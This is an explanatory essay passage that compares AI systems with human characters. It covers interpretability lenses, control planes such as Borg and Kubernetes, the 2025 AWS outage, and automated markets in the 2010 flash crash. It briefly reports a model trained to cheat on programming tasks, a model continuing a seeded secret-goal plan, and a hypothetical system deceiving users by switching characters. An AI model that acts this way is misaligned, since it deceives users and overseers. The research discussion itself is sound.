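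The editing experiments are good evidence that the J-space affects what the model says. They are weaker evidence about the workspace's full contents, because the lens can only find concepts that match single tokens, so its findings will look verbal whatever else is there. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the basic edit worked in only 76 of 192 trials. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic's own models, though Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

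None of this establishes that the model feels anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does. The model also fits a theory of the brain that not all neuroscientists accept. If that theory is wrong about people, the model is less human-like than it seems.

### Arithmetic inside and outside the workspace

A language model's arithmetic can be both like and unlike a person's. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues saw 21, then 42, then 49 reach the top of the lens's list at successive depths. A person would get the same results in the same order.

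A single addition can look much less familiar. Anthropic traced two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku's sum of 36 and 59 by breaking the model's activity into simpler features and estimating how much each contributed to the answer for that one prompt. One path reached roughly 92, and the other found that the last digit was 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. This method is exact whenever the rough path is off by less than 5, so neither path has to do the full addition by itself.

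Dehaene and Naccache see a human parallel to Haiku's false report that it had carried the 1, though they say the evidence is still thin. People can report slow, step-by-step thinking fairly well, but they often invent explanations for other mental processes. In experiments on "choice blindness", people explain choices they did not make. The parallel is limited, because a person who says they carried the 1 has usually just done it.

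The diagram can show which features contributed to one answer in one model, but other models may add differently. Goodfire found circles in Llama, and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes helices, which suggests that unfamiliar methods are common even though the details vary. Nobody has a similar diagram of a human brain adding 36 and 59, so the model's method can only be compared with the one people describe, and their neurons may be doing something odd too.

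### Uneven abilities

Genewein and colleagues list some of the things AI systems had done by 2026, including two jobs that would take a person far longer. One system rewrote a 500,000-line program in a different programming language in under two weeks. Another found, checked and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

In the same year, Marks and colleagues described asking Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed in its preliminary reasoning that it does. It then answered no, corrected itself and apologised for the confusion.

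The comparison is unfair because Haiku is a small model, while the feats came from expensive runs, often with elaborate software around the model. Both lists also consist of examples that somebody found striking. But the Haiku example is hard to blame on poor arithmetic, because the right answer was already on the page. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network had learned two conflicting things about the assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it answers "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions.

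More generally, they compare a model's strange mistakes to those in a book by a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C, where even the chemists will get it wrong. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like slips count as evidence for the character while inhuman ones are attributed to limits of the network that portrays it. An error affects someone who relies on the answer however it is explained, so a forecaster can't ignore the inhuman ones.

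### Differences that no character removes

A language model could have a perfectly human character and still be in a very unhuman position. Genewein and colleagues count copying and pausing among the advantages of being digital, which they say grow with computing power. If one copy of a model had spent a year learning a company's accounts, the company could run 10,000 copies at the end of the tax year, each starting with what that copy had learned, and stop most of them the following week. Near-identical instances can also pool their experience by averaging the adjustments that each would make to the network. If 1,000 instances handle 50 cases each, all of them can learn from 50,000 cases.

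Pooling experience has a limit, because watching someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn to make good ones. Digital hardware may also use more energy than an analog system such as a brain. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep, compact ideas partly because they communicate slowly. A machine that can transfer everything might have less need to summarise it.

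These differences also limit what a character learned from human writing can do. Marks and colleagues point out that fiction has few characters who are comfortable with being switched off, lack lasting memory or cooperate with many copies of themselves. In such situations, the network may fall back on stories about AI. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words implying that it had a secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips. Its post-training seems unlikely to have encouraged that goal, but the goal is famous in writing about dangerous AI.

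### Whether the character would survive more training

Much recent post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This can reward any method that works, whereas pretraining rewards the network for matching human text. AlphaZero learned chess through reinforcement learning, so its skill doesn't come from imitating human characters. If reinforcement learning came to dominate the training of language models, they might also rely less on human characters.

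Marks and colleagues argue that a pretrained network can already portray characters who pursue goals, so adapting one of them is probably easier than building a new goal-seeking mechanism from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, but the three researchers did not find that thinking of an assistant as a character had become less useful for predicting what it does. This is their impression, and they have not measured it.

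Experiments have given conflicting evidence on whether post-training teaches language models anything fundamentally new. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining text, which suggests that later training mostly draws out existing abilities. But Donoway and colleagues (2025) trained small models on hard chess puzzles, and the models seemed to gain new abilities.

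There is also some direct evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a character. In one case, training made a model's character worse but left it recognisably human. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained the model first on documents that describe cheating and then with reinforcement learning, and it learned to cheat on programming tasks. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens as the model began to answer an ordinary programming request, and found words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which were absent from a comparison model. These words came from training on the documents, and reinforcement learning made them stronger.

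However, the lens produces words, so it can't reveal a motive for which there is no word. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently practised behaviour might bypass the J-space, as writing Spanish does, and reinforcement learning involves a lot of practice. The lens may therefore be least informative about the changes that matter most here.

Every reply can also come from a human-like character while the system as a whole does not behave like one. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked, but the system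 still deceives the user. Switching requires only a rule for choosing which character answers, not beliefs or a personality.

The researchers expect such a switch to be simple, and they think developers could predict its effect from the training. They are less confident about training that no longer resembles conversation, such as learning to interpret industrial sensors or to operate equipment in hundreds of factories. A human-like character would be much less useful in a system that does such work, although one might remain in the part that talks to people.

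## Cloud control planes: software that runs data centres

Large data centres already depend on software that operates thousands of machines and has no character. The biggest operators have too many computers for staff to manage individually, so programs assign work to machines, restart whatever stops, and move work off broken hardware. These programs form the control plane, and the search engines, mail services and databases they manage form the data plane. Together, the two planes look a lot like superintelligence as coupled automation.

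### Desired state and actual state

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Google's control plane, Borg. Borg divides Google's machines into cells, with a median size of about 10,000 machines. Each cell has a central controller, the Borgmaster. Every machine runs a small program, the Borglet, which starts and stops work there and reports the machine's condition.

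To run a program, a developer writes a configuration file that gives the number of copies, the processor time and memory each copy needs, and a priority. The file usually doesn't name machines or list steps. Borg's software works out how to produce the result the file describes.

Google's engineers made this idea more explicit in Kubernetes, an open-source system that drew on their experience with Borg. Every object in Kubernetes has a "spec", which holds its desired state, and a "status", which holds its current state (Burns, Grant and colleagues, 2016, *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes*). A controller is a small program that compares the desired state with what it can observe, acts to reduce the difference, and then repeats the process. Engineers call this reconciliation. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* uses a thermostat as its example.

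Suppose the spec calls for 50 copies of a web server and only 47 are running. The controller creates three more. It would do the same whether the missing copies had crashed or someone had deleted them by mistake. If the controller itself crashes after creating two, its replacement counts 49 and creates one. A program following a list of steps would first have to work out which step it had reached. Burns and colleagues say the loops are robust because they rely on observation in this way.

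A controller can also build on another controller's work. When demand rises, a program called an autoscaler might change the desired number of copies from 50 to 80. The controller that counts copies will find 30 missing and create them, so the autoscaler needs no instructions for doing so. Burns and colleagues call this "control through choreography". They chose it over a single central coordinator, which they think is easier to build at first but tends to become brittle.

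Sometimes two control loops together do something useful that neither does alone. Kubernetes controllers use labels, such as "front end" or "production", to find the copies of a program they manage. If a copy misbehaves, an engineer can remove its label. The load balancer, which shares out requests among the copies, then stops sending any to that one. The replication controller counts one copy too few and starts another. The faulty copy keeps running, so the engineer can examine it.

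Labels can also lead two controllers to manage the same copies. If one had a target of three and the other a target of five, one could keep deleting the copies the other kept creating, much like the two temperature controllers in one room. Burns and colleagues leave prevention to the people who configure the system.

### What happens when a machine fails

Suppose a developer has asked Borg for 50 copies of a program, and a machine running one of them loses power at three in the morning. Borg recovers as follows:

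1. The Borgmaster contacts every Borglet every few seconds. After several attempts without a reply, it marks the machine as down and treats the copy as needing a new place.
2. The scheduler, a separate program, works through the waiting tasks from high priority to low. For the lost copy, it looks for machines that meet the developer's conditions and have enough room. To save time, it examines machines in random order and stops once it has enough candidates.
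3. It scores the candidates. A machine scores better if, for example, it already has the program's files or doesn't share a power supply with the other copies.
4. If the best machine is too full, Borg kills lower-priority tasks there, and those tasks go back into the queue.
5. The Borglet on the chosen machine installs and starts the program. A typical start takes about 25 seconds, most of it spent installing files.
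6. Borg records the new location in a shared file, so other programs can find the copy.

If the first machine comes back, the Borgmaster sends its Borglet a command to kill the old copy, so that there aren't 51 copies running. The developer doesn't have to do any of this.

The developer sets the objective, 50 copies at a certain priority, in a file. Google's engineers wrote the scoring criteria. Quotas, which limit how much each user can request, come from planning and pricing outside Borg. An autoscaler may change the number of copies, but only under a rule that somebody configured. Borg would keep 50 copies of a useless program running as reliably as it runs Gmail, because recovery uses no information about what the program is for.

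Kubernetes divides the job of replacing a failed copy of a service among several components. According to LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?*, one component stores the records, another assigns copies to machines, and a controller creates the replacement. Together these programs keep the service up by comparing numbers, and none of them "wants" it to stay up.

### AI in the control plane

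In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that neural networks trained on past sensor readings had cut the energy used for cooling in Google's data centres by up to 40%. That system made recommendations to staff, but by 2018 a later version controlled the cooling directly, saving about 30% on average. Every five minutes it predicted how many possible settings would affect energy use and chose the best within safety limits. The neural networks could predict better than a thermostat, but people still set the goal. Ordinary control software checked each choice, and operators could take over.

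AlphaEvolve, a more recent DeepMind system, can change the control plane's own rules. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), language models propose changes to a program, automated tests score each new version, and the system makes further changes to the most promising versions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person must first supply the instructions, a starting program and the scoring test.

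DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find a new rule for Borg's scheduler. The rule rates how well a machine fits a task, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), and VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* adds that its target is stranded resources. These are resources that no task can use because the machine has run out of something else. For example, suppose a task needs 2 processor cores and 38 GB of memory, and two machines have room for it:

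| | Free before | Free after taking the task |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 10 cores, 40 GB | 8 cores, 2 GB |
| Machine B | 3 cores, 40 GB | 1 core, 2 GB |

Putting the task on machine A probably strands eight cores, because few tasks can run in 2 GB. Machine B is a better choice, and choosing it leaves A free for a large task. Borg's earlier scoring was designed to avoid stranding, so AlphaEvolve improved on a rule that engineers had worked on for years.

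DeepMind says the new rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, and that it had been in use for over a year by May 2025. In a fleet of a million identical machines, that would be like gaining 7,000. The rule is a short piece of code that engineers can read and debug. Language models helped write it beforehand, but the scheduler, Borg, applies it without running a language model.

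AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, which take a huge amount of computing to train. This creates a feedback loop in which AI improves the infrastructure that trains later AI. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which reduced total training time by 1%. It proposed a simpler circuit for one of Google's AI chips, and engineers adopted the circuit for an upcoming chip after checking that it still worked correctly.

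The two training figures give some idea of how strong the loop is. If a calculation takes up a fraction *f* of training time and becomes *s* times as fast, the saving is

*f* × (1 − 1/*s*).

With *s* = 1.23, the bracket is about 0.19, so a total saving of 1% means *f* is about 5%. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the calculation instantaneous, training would have taken only about 5% less time. To keep saving time, engineers must keep finding new parts of the process to improve. The loop exists, but these gains are far from an explosion in capability.

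It may still speed up research in a way this sum misses, because DeepMind says work on such calculations now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of experts' time. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system's algorithms are now in use across critical parts of Google's infrastructure. One of them cut the extra disk writing done by Spanner, a Google database, by 20%, according to daily.dev's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the same announcement. Google Cloud customers got a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025, and general release followed in July 2026, according to an updated announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

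All these uses need a test that can score a proposal automatically. It is fairly easy to score how tightly a rule packs tasks onto machines, but much harder to score how a control plane will behave in a failure nobody has thought of.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, had a failure of this kind on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began in the Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. According to heise's *AWS Outage*, the messaging app Signal was down for hours, and Amazon's video and music streaming were also affected.

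Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that turns names such as web addresses into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS maintains them automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* describes the two components that do this. The DNS Planner monitors the machines that receive DynamoDB's traffic and regularly writes a plan of which addresses each name should lead to. A DNS Enactor then changes the actual records to match the plan. For safety, AWS runs three independent Enactors in separate locations.

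AWS did not publish the plans' numbers, so call the older plan 10 and the newer one 50. The failure went like this:

1. Enactor A checked that plan 10 was newer than the last plan applied, which it was. It then began updating the records but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner went on producing plans. Enactor B picked up plan 50 and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. Enactor B started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
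4. Enactor A finally reached DynamoDB's main regional record and overwrote plan 50 with plan 10. It did not repeat its check, which was now badly out of date.
5. Enactor B's clean-up deleted plan 10, which was now the plan in use. This removed every address from the record.

Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. Checking a plan before applying it and deleting old plans afterwards are both reasonable steps, and an Enactor normally finishes so quickly that its check is still valid.

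The empty record was a huge gap between desired and actual state, but the automation could not close it. Deleting the plan in use had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented all three Enactors from applying any new plan. Apparently no component had a rule against leaving a name with no addresses. The record became empty at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers found the cause by 12:38 am and had restored the DNS information by 2:25 am.

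Restoring the database did not end the outage. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each of its physical servers, a temporary record that lets the management software make changes on that server. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while the database was unreachable. Virtual machines already running stayed up, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease.

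When DynamoDB came back, the management software tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many leases that renewals timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 am engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which cleared their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am.

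The backlog then delayed network settings, so new virtual machines started before their settings arrived. As a result, automatic health checks on the load balancers alternately failed and passed, and the software kept removing working equipment from service and putting it back. This overloaded the health-checking system, whose delays triggered an automatic response that removed more capacity. Engineers switched that response off at 9:36 am, and all the healthy equipment came back into service.

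AWS says the event ended at 2:20 pm, more than 14 hours after it began, though some customers' databases were unavailable until the next morning. It then disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It had also switched off automation as part of the repair.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

The collapse in EC2 continued after the original fault, in DynamoDB, had been fixed. This looks like a metastable failure, although AWS does not use the term. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) describes a metastable failure as one in which a shock, such as a burst of traffic, reduces how much work a system gets done, and the system stays in that state after the shock has gone. An ordinary overload, by contrast, ends when the extra load does.

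The best-known kind is a retry storm. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulate a server that can handle 35 messages per time step and normally receives 30. If a request gets no answer within four steps, the software sends it again, and keeps doing so every four steps. Whether the server recovers from a burst of traffic depends on how long the queue is when the burst ends:

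| Messages in the queue | Wait | Times each new request goes out | New messages per step | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3 steps | 1 | 30 | Shrinks by 5 per step |
| 350 | 10 steps | 3 | 90 | Grows by 55 per step |

In the second case, users are making no more requests than usual, but the server spends most of its time on repeated requests. The wait gets longer, which causes more repeats. The queue lengths here are illustrative, and the repeats take a few steps to build up. In the simulation, a small burst caused only a brief disruption, while a larger one made the backlog grow without limit.

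The usual remedy is to turn users away until the queue clears. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that it is better for the server to handle first attempts before repeats, so that it can recover without turning anyone away. Waiting longer before each new repeat also works, but slows some requests down.

They trace such failures to cycles between components that would each settle down if left alone. In one case, from a large gaming platform, a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Some servers crashed, and the rest became so busy that they stopped sending the regular signals that show a server is working. The manager treated these servers as crashed, so it put them to sleep and woke idle ones. Putting servers to sleep was almost instant, but waking them took much longer. By the time the new servers were ready, the old ones were asleep, so the new ones became overloaded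 and stopped sending signals too. The cycle continued even after the crashed servers had recovered.

The researchers' solution is to delay every sleep command until the replacements are awake. The delay must be longer than the time a server takes to wake plus the time the manager waits for a missing signal. If these are 120 and 30 seconds, the delay must exceed 150 seconds. They prove that this design recovers, assuming for simplicity that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. A designer could adopt it without knowing that busy servers go silent, which is useful because such links are hard to foresee. In another incident, the link was heat. After the air conditioning failed, a temperature manager put an overheated server to sleep, and a load balancer treated the server as idle and gave it more work.

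Failures like these also happen outside giant companies. *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, looked for them in public incident reports from organisations of many sizes. The paper that introduced the idea, *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), called protection against unknown cases an open problem. Researchers have since made some progress on prediction. In May 2025, five months before the AWS outage, *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, by Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, presented tools for finding the conditions that make a service vulnerable. These tools can only find problems in what an engineer has modelled, and most engineers probably wouldn't include the air conditioning.

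Borg has some built-in protection. Borglets report only when the Borgmaster contacts them, so a recovering Borgmaster isn't flooded with messages. Borg also limits how quickly it moves tasks off unreachable machines, because it cannot distinguish thousands of dead machines from a network fault that has cut off thousands of healthy ones. In the second case, a mass move would create a great deal of unnecessary work. Tasks keep running even if every copy of the Borgmaster fails.

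### How human-like a control plane is

A control plane's inner workings are partly familiar. Borg's scheduler rules out machines that can't run a task and then picks the best of the rest, much as a taxi dispatcher rules out drivers who are too far away before choosing one. But the dispatcher knows what a taxi is for, while the scheduler works only with resource figures, constraints and scores. Engineers can read its method in the code, which they can't do with a language model's arithmetic, but it is harder to predict how the control plane's parts will behave together.

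A control plane has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. Each controller has a target, and people choose the targets or the rules that set them. Some of its behaviour could still look like a will to survive. Google runs five copies of each Borgmaster, and if the leading copy fails, the others usually elect a new leader within about ten seconds. Engineers built this in because the service needs a working Borgmaster. This doesn't mean the system would resist being shut down, and AWS was able to switch off its DNS automation worldwide. Bostrom argues that many different goals would give a system reasons to preserve itself, but his argument applies to systems that can reason about how to achieve their goals, and these controllers can't.

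It is also hard to say how many individuals there are. A Borg cell has one Borgmaster for most purposes, but it runs as five copies, and each of the cell's thousands of machines has its own Borglet. Engineers can save the Borgmaster's state and load it into a simulator to replay a fault. Google keeps its cells independent to make a failure in one less likely to spread, so the boundaries between these "individuals" are an engineering choice. AWS also divides its systems into regions, but they are not fully independent. During the outage, some customers in every region had trouble using Redshift, another database service, because it relied on a component in Northern Virginia.

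Control planes can report on themselves in narrow but practical ways. If a task is stuck in the queue, Borg gives the user a "why pending?" explanation and suggests changes to the request that would help it fit. The reports can be wrong, as when AWS's health checks failed for healthy equipment. Neither system can explain a new kind of breakdown. Verma and colleagues admit that finding the root cause can be challenging even for people with good debugging tools.

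A control plane differs from a person most in speed and scale. Some Borg cells receive more than 10,000 new tasks a minute. If a person took ten seconds to choose a machine for each task, keeping up with one such cell would require nearly 1,700 people working without a break. In practice, one engineer can look after tens of thousands of machines. No human team could do this work at that pace, so the system is superhuman in its own field.

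Its abilities are otherwise extremely narrow. Borg can run a program that designs bridges, but it can't assess whether anybody needs a bridge or whether the design is any good. It can manage almost any program because its work doesn't depend on what the program does, and this makes control planes a plausible foundation for a much broader system. Borg only chooses which machine runs a program, so a broad system would also need a way to choose the right program for an unfamiliar problem. It would also need a substitute for the AWS engineers, who worked out why the automation had stopped working and which parts of it to switch off.

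## Automated financial markets and the crash of 6 May 2010

AWS could switch off its DNS automation worldwide because it owned every part of it. Electronic stock and futures markets also run mostly on software, but thousands of rival firms own the programs, and no central controller like Borgmaster assigns them work. The programs affect one another mainly through prices.

### How prices connect the programs

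Such a market centres on an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. The book that mattered most in the 2010 crash was for the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* (2017), the exchange's software fills the orders with the best prices first, and fills those at the same price in the order they arrived. Traders can see the quantities on offer up to ten price steps away, but not who placed the orders.

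Several kinds of program use the book:

- A **market maker** offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. It tries not to hold much of anything for long.
- An **execution algorithm** splits a large order into many small ones, so that the whole order doesn't hit the market at once.
- An **arbitrage** program looks for two prices that ought to match. If the E-mini is cheaper than the shares in the index, it buys the E-mini and sells the shares, which pushes the two prices together.

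Each of these programs reads the order book and recent prices, and its own orders change both. This couples every program in the market to every other without their needing to exchange messages, even when their owners have never heard of each other.

The strength of the coupling depends on how many orders are waiting. In early May 2010 there were typically about 500 contracts at the best price. Suppose a program sells 50 contracts at once when the best offer to buy is at 1,100.00. With 500 contracts waiting, the price doesn't move. If 99% of the waiting orders disappear, leaving 5 contracts at each step of 0.25, the same sale by the unchanged program uses up the orders at ten prices, and the last contract sells at 1,097.75.

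The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices let people use knowledge that no single person has. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know about the mine. In this sense, a market in normal conditions allocates scarce tin, although no participant has the information to do it alone. A market could also match an unfamiliar job with a suitable program, which Borg has no way to do, because the firm that expects to do the job most cheaply can offer the lowest price. Somebody would still have to judge whether the job was done well.

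Hayek's argument depends on traders who act on what they know about tin. A program that sells only because the price has fallen adds no such knowledge, and if many programs do this, the price mostly reflects their reactions to one another. A price is also a single number that doesn't include the reasons behind it, so a trader who sees it fall can't tell whether somebody has bad news or is just in a hurry to sell. And because a market weighs people's needs by how much they can pay, even a well-functioning one doesn't determine what would be best overall.

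### Thirty-six minutes

The standard account of the crash is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the American regulators of futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC). Markets were already nervous that day. In slides for a meeting later that month, SEC and CFTC (2010) noted that expected volatility was up and the euro was falling. At 2:32 pm Eastern time, a mutual fund company started an execution algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on shares it owned. The report doesn't name the company, but CNNMoney (2010) notes that other outlets had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not meant to disrupt the market.

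The algorithm was programmed to trade at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

| Time (pm) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Selling begins. Fast traders, other buyers and arbitrage programs buy the contracts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce what they are holding, and the price falls sharply. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and end up with only about 200 more than they started with. |
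| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level that morning. The exchange's software pauses trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stops falling and soon begins to recover. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the drop. |

By the time of the pause, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. On the three previous days, an average of about 5,900 contracts had traded each minute. At that volume, the algorithm would have sold about 530 a minute under its 9% rule and taken well over two hours to finish. It finished in about 20 minutes because volume was much higher.

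Some of that volume came from the algorithm itself, which created a feedback loop. Suppose that other traders account for *E* contracts a minute whatever happens, and that fast traders resell each contract from the algorithm *r* times. Volume in minute *t* is then

*V*ₜ = *E* + 0.09(1 + *r*)*V*ₜ₋₁.

Whether this settles down depends on *r*:

| Resales per contract (*r*) | Multiplier on last minute's volume | Volume eventually reaches |
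|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1.1 *E* |
| 5 | 0.54 | 2.2 *E* |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10 *E* |
| 11 | 1.08 | No limit |

Much like the two temperature controllers in one room, the selling rule and resale create a runaway loop only in combination, and only when *r* is above about 10. The rule is harmless without resale, and fast resale may be harmless without a rule that sells faster as volume rises. Nobody has measured *r* for that afternoon, and news would also have raised *E*, so the calculation only illustrates how the loop could work.

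High volume normally suggests that a large sell order will be easy to fill. Here it was a bad sign, because traders who didn't want to keep the contracts were reselling the same ones to one another. The algorithm could not distinguish this trading from real demand.

The five-second pause was also automatic. Kirilenko and colleagues describe the safeguard, Stop Logic, which prevents a chain of automatic sell orders from moving the price by more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade, and the market then reopened with an auction. This gave buyers time to come back. The algorithm still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than it had sold before the pause, and it kept selling them as the price rose. So its selling alone can't explain the crash, which also happened because hardly any buyers were left.

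The pause applied only to futures, and many shares kept falling. Arbitrage programs had already spread the selling to the stock market by buying E-minis and selling shares or funds that held those shares. According to CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, the New York Stock Exchange restricted trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture under its own safeguard, and orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. At 2:47:54, more than two minutes after E-mini trading resumed, Accenture shares sold for one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Exchanges later cancelled many of these trades.

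### Disputes about the official account

CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the orders were executing. It also said its safeguards had worked as designed. The figures are right, but they are weak evidence against the emphasis on the seller, because total volume counts a contract again each time it is resold. The order was very large compared with the number of contracts that anyone wanted to keep. CME also had an interest in defending its market.

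Accounts differ on whether the algorithm sold aggressively, meaning with orders that would trade immediately. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the algorithm never placed such orders. Kirilenko and colleagues cite research by Menkveld and Yueshen that found about half of its sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately.

Deliberate manipulation may also have contributed. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020), published by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, includes illegal spoofing among the main causes. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing the E-mini, including on the day of the crash, and he later pleaded guilty. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed. But if false orders can mislead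 programs that rely on the order book, those programs can be manipulated through the same book that coordinates them.

### What the fastest traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May that identified the accounts on both sides. More than 15,000 accounts traded. To find the intermediaries, they looked for accounts that traded at least 10 contracts on one of the first three days and kept their holdings small relative to their trading, both during the day and at its end. They labelled the 16 most active of these "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". On the three days before the crash, about 15 High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of all trading volume.

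The fast accounts could absorb very little of a big sale. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than about 1,500. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of the excess, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time.

The researchers then tested whether the fast accounts behaved differently during the crash. For each second, they compared changes in each account group's holdings with changes in the price over that second and the previous 20. This relationship did not change detectably for the fast accounts during the 13 minutes of falling prices, but it did for the market makers, some of whom stopped trading.

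So the fastest programs apparently helped to produce the crash by trading as they did every day. But this is a statistical result about one group, and failing to detect a change in its behaviour doesn't prove there wasn't one. The data also leave out orders that never led to a trade, so the fast accounts could have cancelled far more offers than usual without the researchers seeing it.

On normal days, too, the fast accounts didn't behave quite as people expect market makers to. They made about 34% of the purchases that accepted existing offers to sell. Their share was 58% in the last 100 contracts before the price rose and 15% in the first 100 afterwards. They were taking the last offers at the old price before slower traders updated them, then letting others buy at the new price. In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the fast traders did not cause the crash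 but contributed to it by trading immediately, ahead of others. The abstract of the published version makes the narrower claim that their trading pattern didn't change.

### Crashes too fast for people to see

The 2010 crash lasted long enough for people to watch it, but Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) looked for much shorter crashes and spikes in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*. They counted each time a share price rose or fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds. According to Gizmodo, they found 18,520 of these events between January 2006 and February 2011. The events became more common as their duration fell below human reaction time. The researchers concluded that at this speed markets enter a new "all-machine phase" in which groups of programs respond to one another and people can't intervene.

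The count shows that sudden price moves were common, but not that feedback between programs caused them. A single large order could also cause such a move if the order book was thin. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested this possibility on S&P 500 shares and found 5,529 events in 2007 and 2008. In 57% of the crashes and 60% of the spikes, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5%. In 40% of the crashes and 45% of the spikes, a single order was enough to meet the 0.8% threshold.

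A person could have placed those orders. A thin order book also seems to matter. Goldman Sachs shares, whose book had many empty price levels, had 124 events in 2008, while Apple shares, whose book was much fuller, had nine.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame market rules for many of the events. American exchanges had to respect the best price on each exchange, but not the next-best ones. Suppose exchange A has one buyer at $20.00 and the next at $19.70, while exchange B has a small buyer at $19.99 and a large one at $19.98. A trader using an intermarket sweep order could sell to the best buyer on each exchange and then keep selling on A at $19.70, although B still had a buyer at $19.98. Braun and colleagues report that Golub's team traced about 68% of the events in a similar dataset to such orders.

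This is a serious objection to treating all 18,520 events as evidence of a new machine ecology, but it doesn't rule out feedback in the remaining cases. Braun and colleagues had times only to the nearest second and used data from a financial crisis, and they say that a study with more precise times would be desirable. A large order can also come from a program, and programs may have thinned the order book by withdrawing their offers. Whatever caused these events, their speed isn't in dispute, and each was over before anyone could have decided how to respond.

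### One faulty component

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. An SEC investigation traced the loss to one of the eight servers that sent out its customers' orders. Knight had installed new software on the other seven. The eighth still had an old function, unused for years, and the new software used the same on-off setting that had once activated it. When customers' orders arrived, this server kept sending out further orders without tracking that the customers' orders had already been filled. Knight's system made over four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

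The company's staff then removed the new software from the seven healthy servers. This made things worse because those servers also still had the old function and began to run it. The company survived only with emergency investment.

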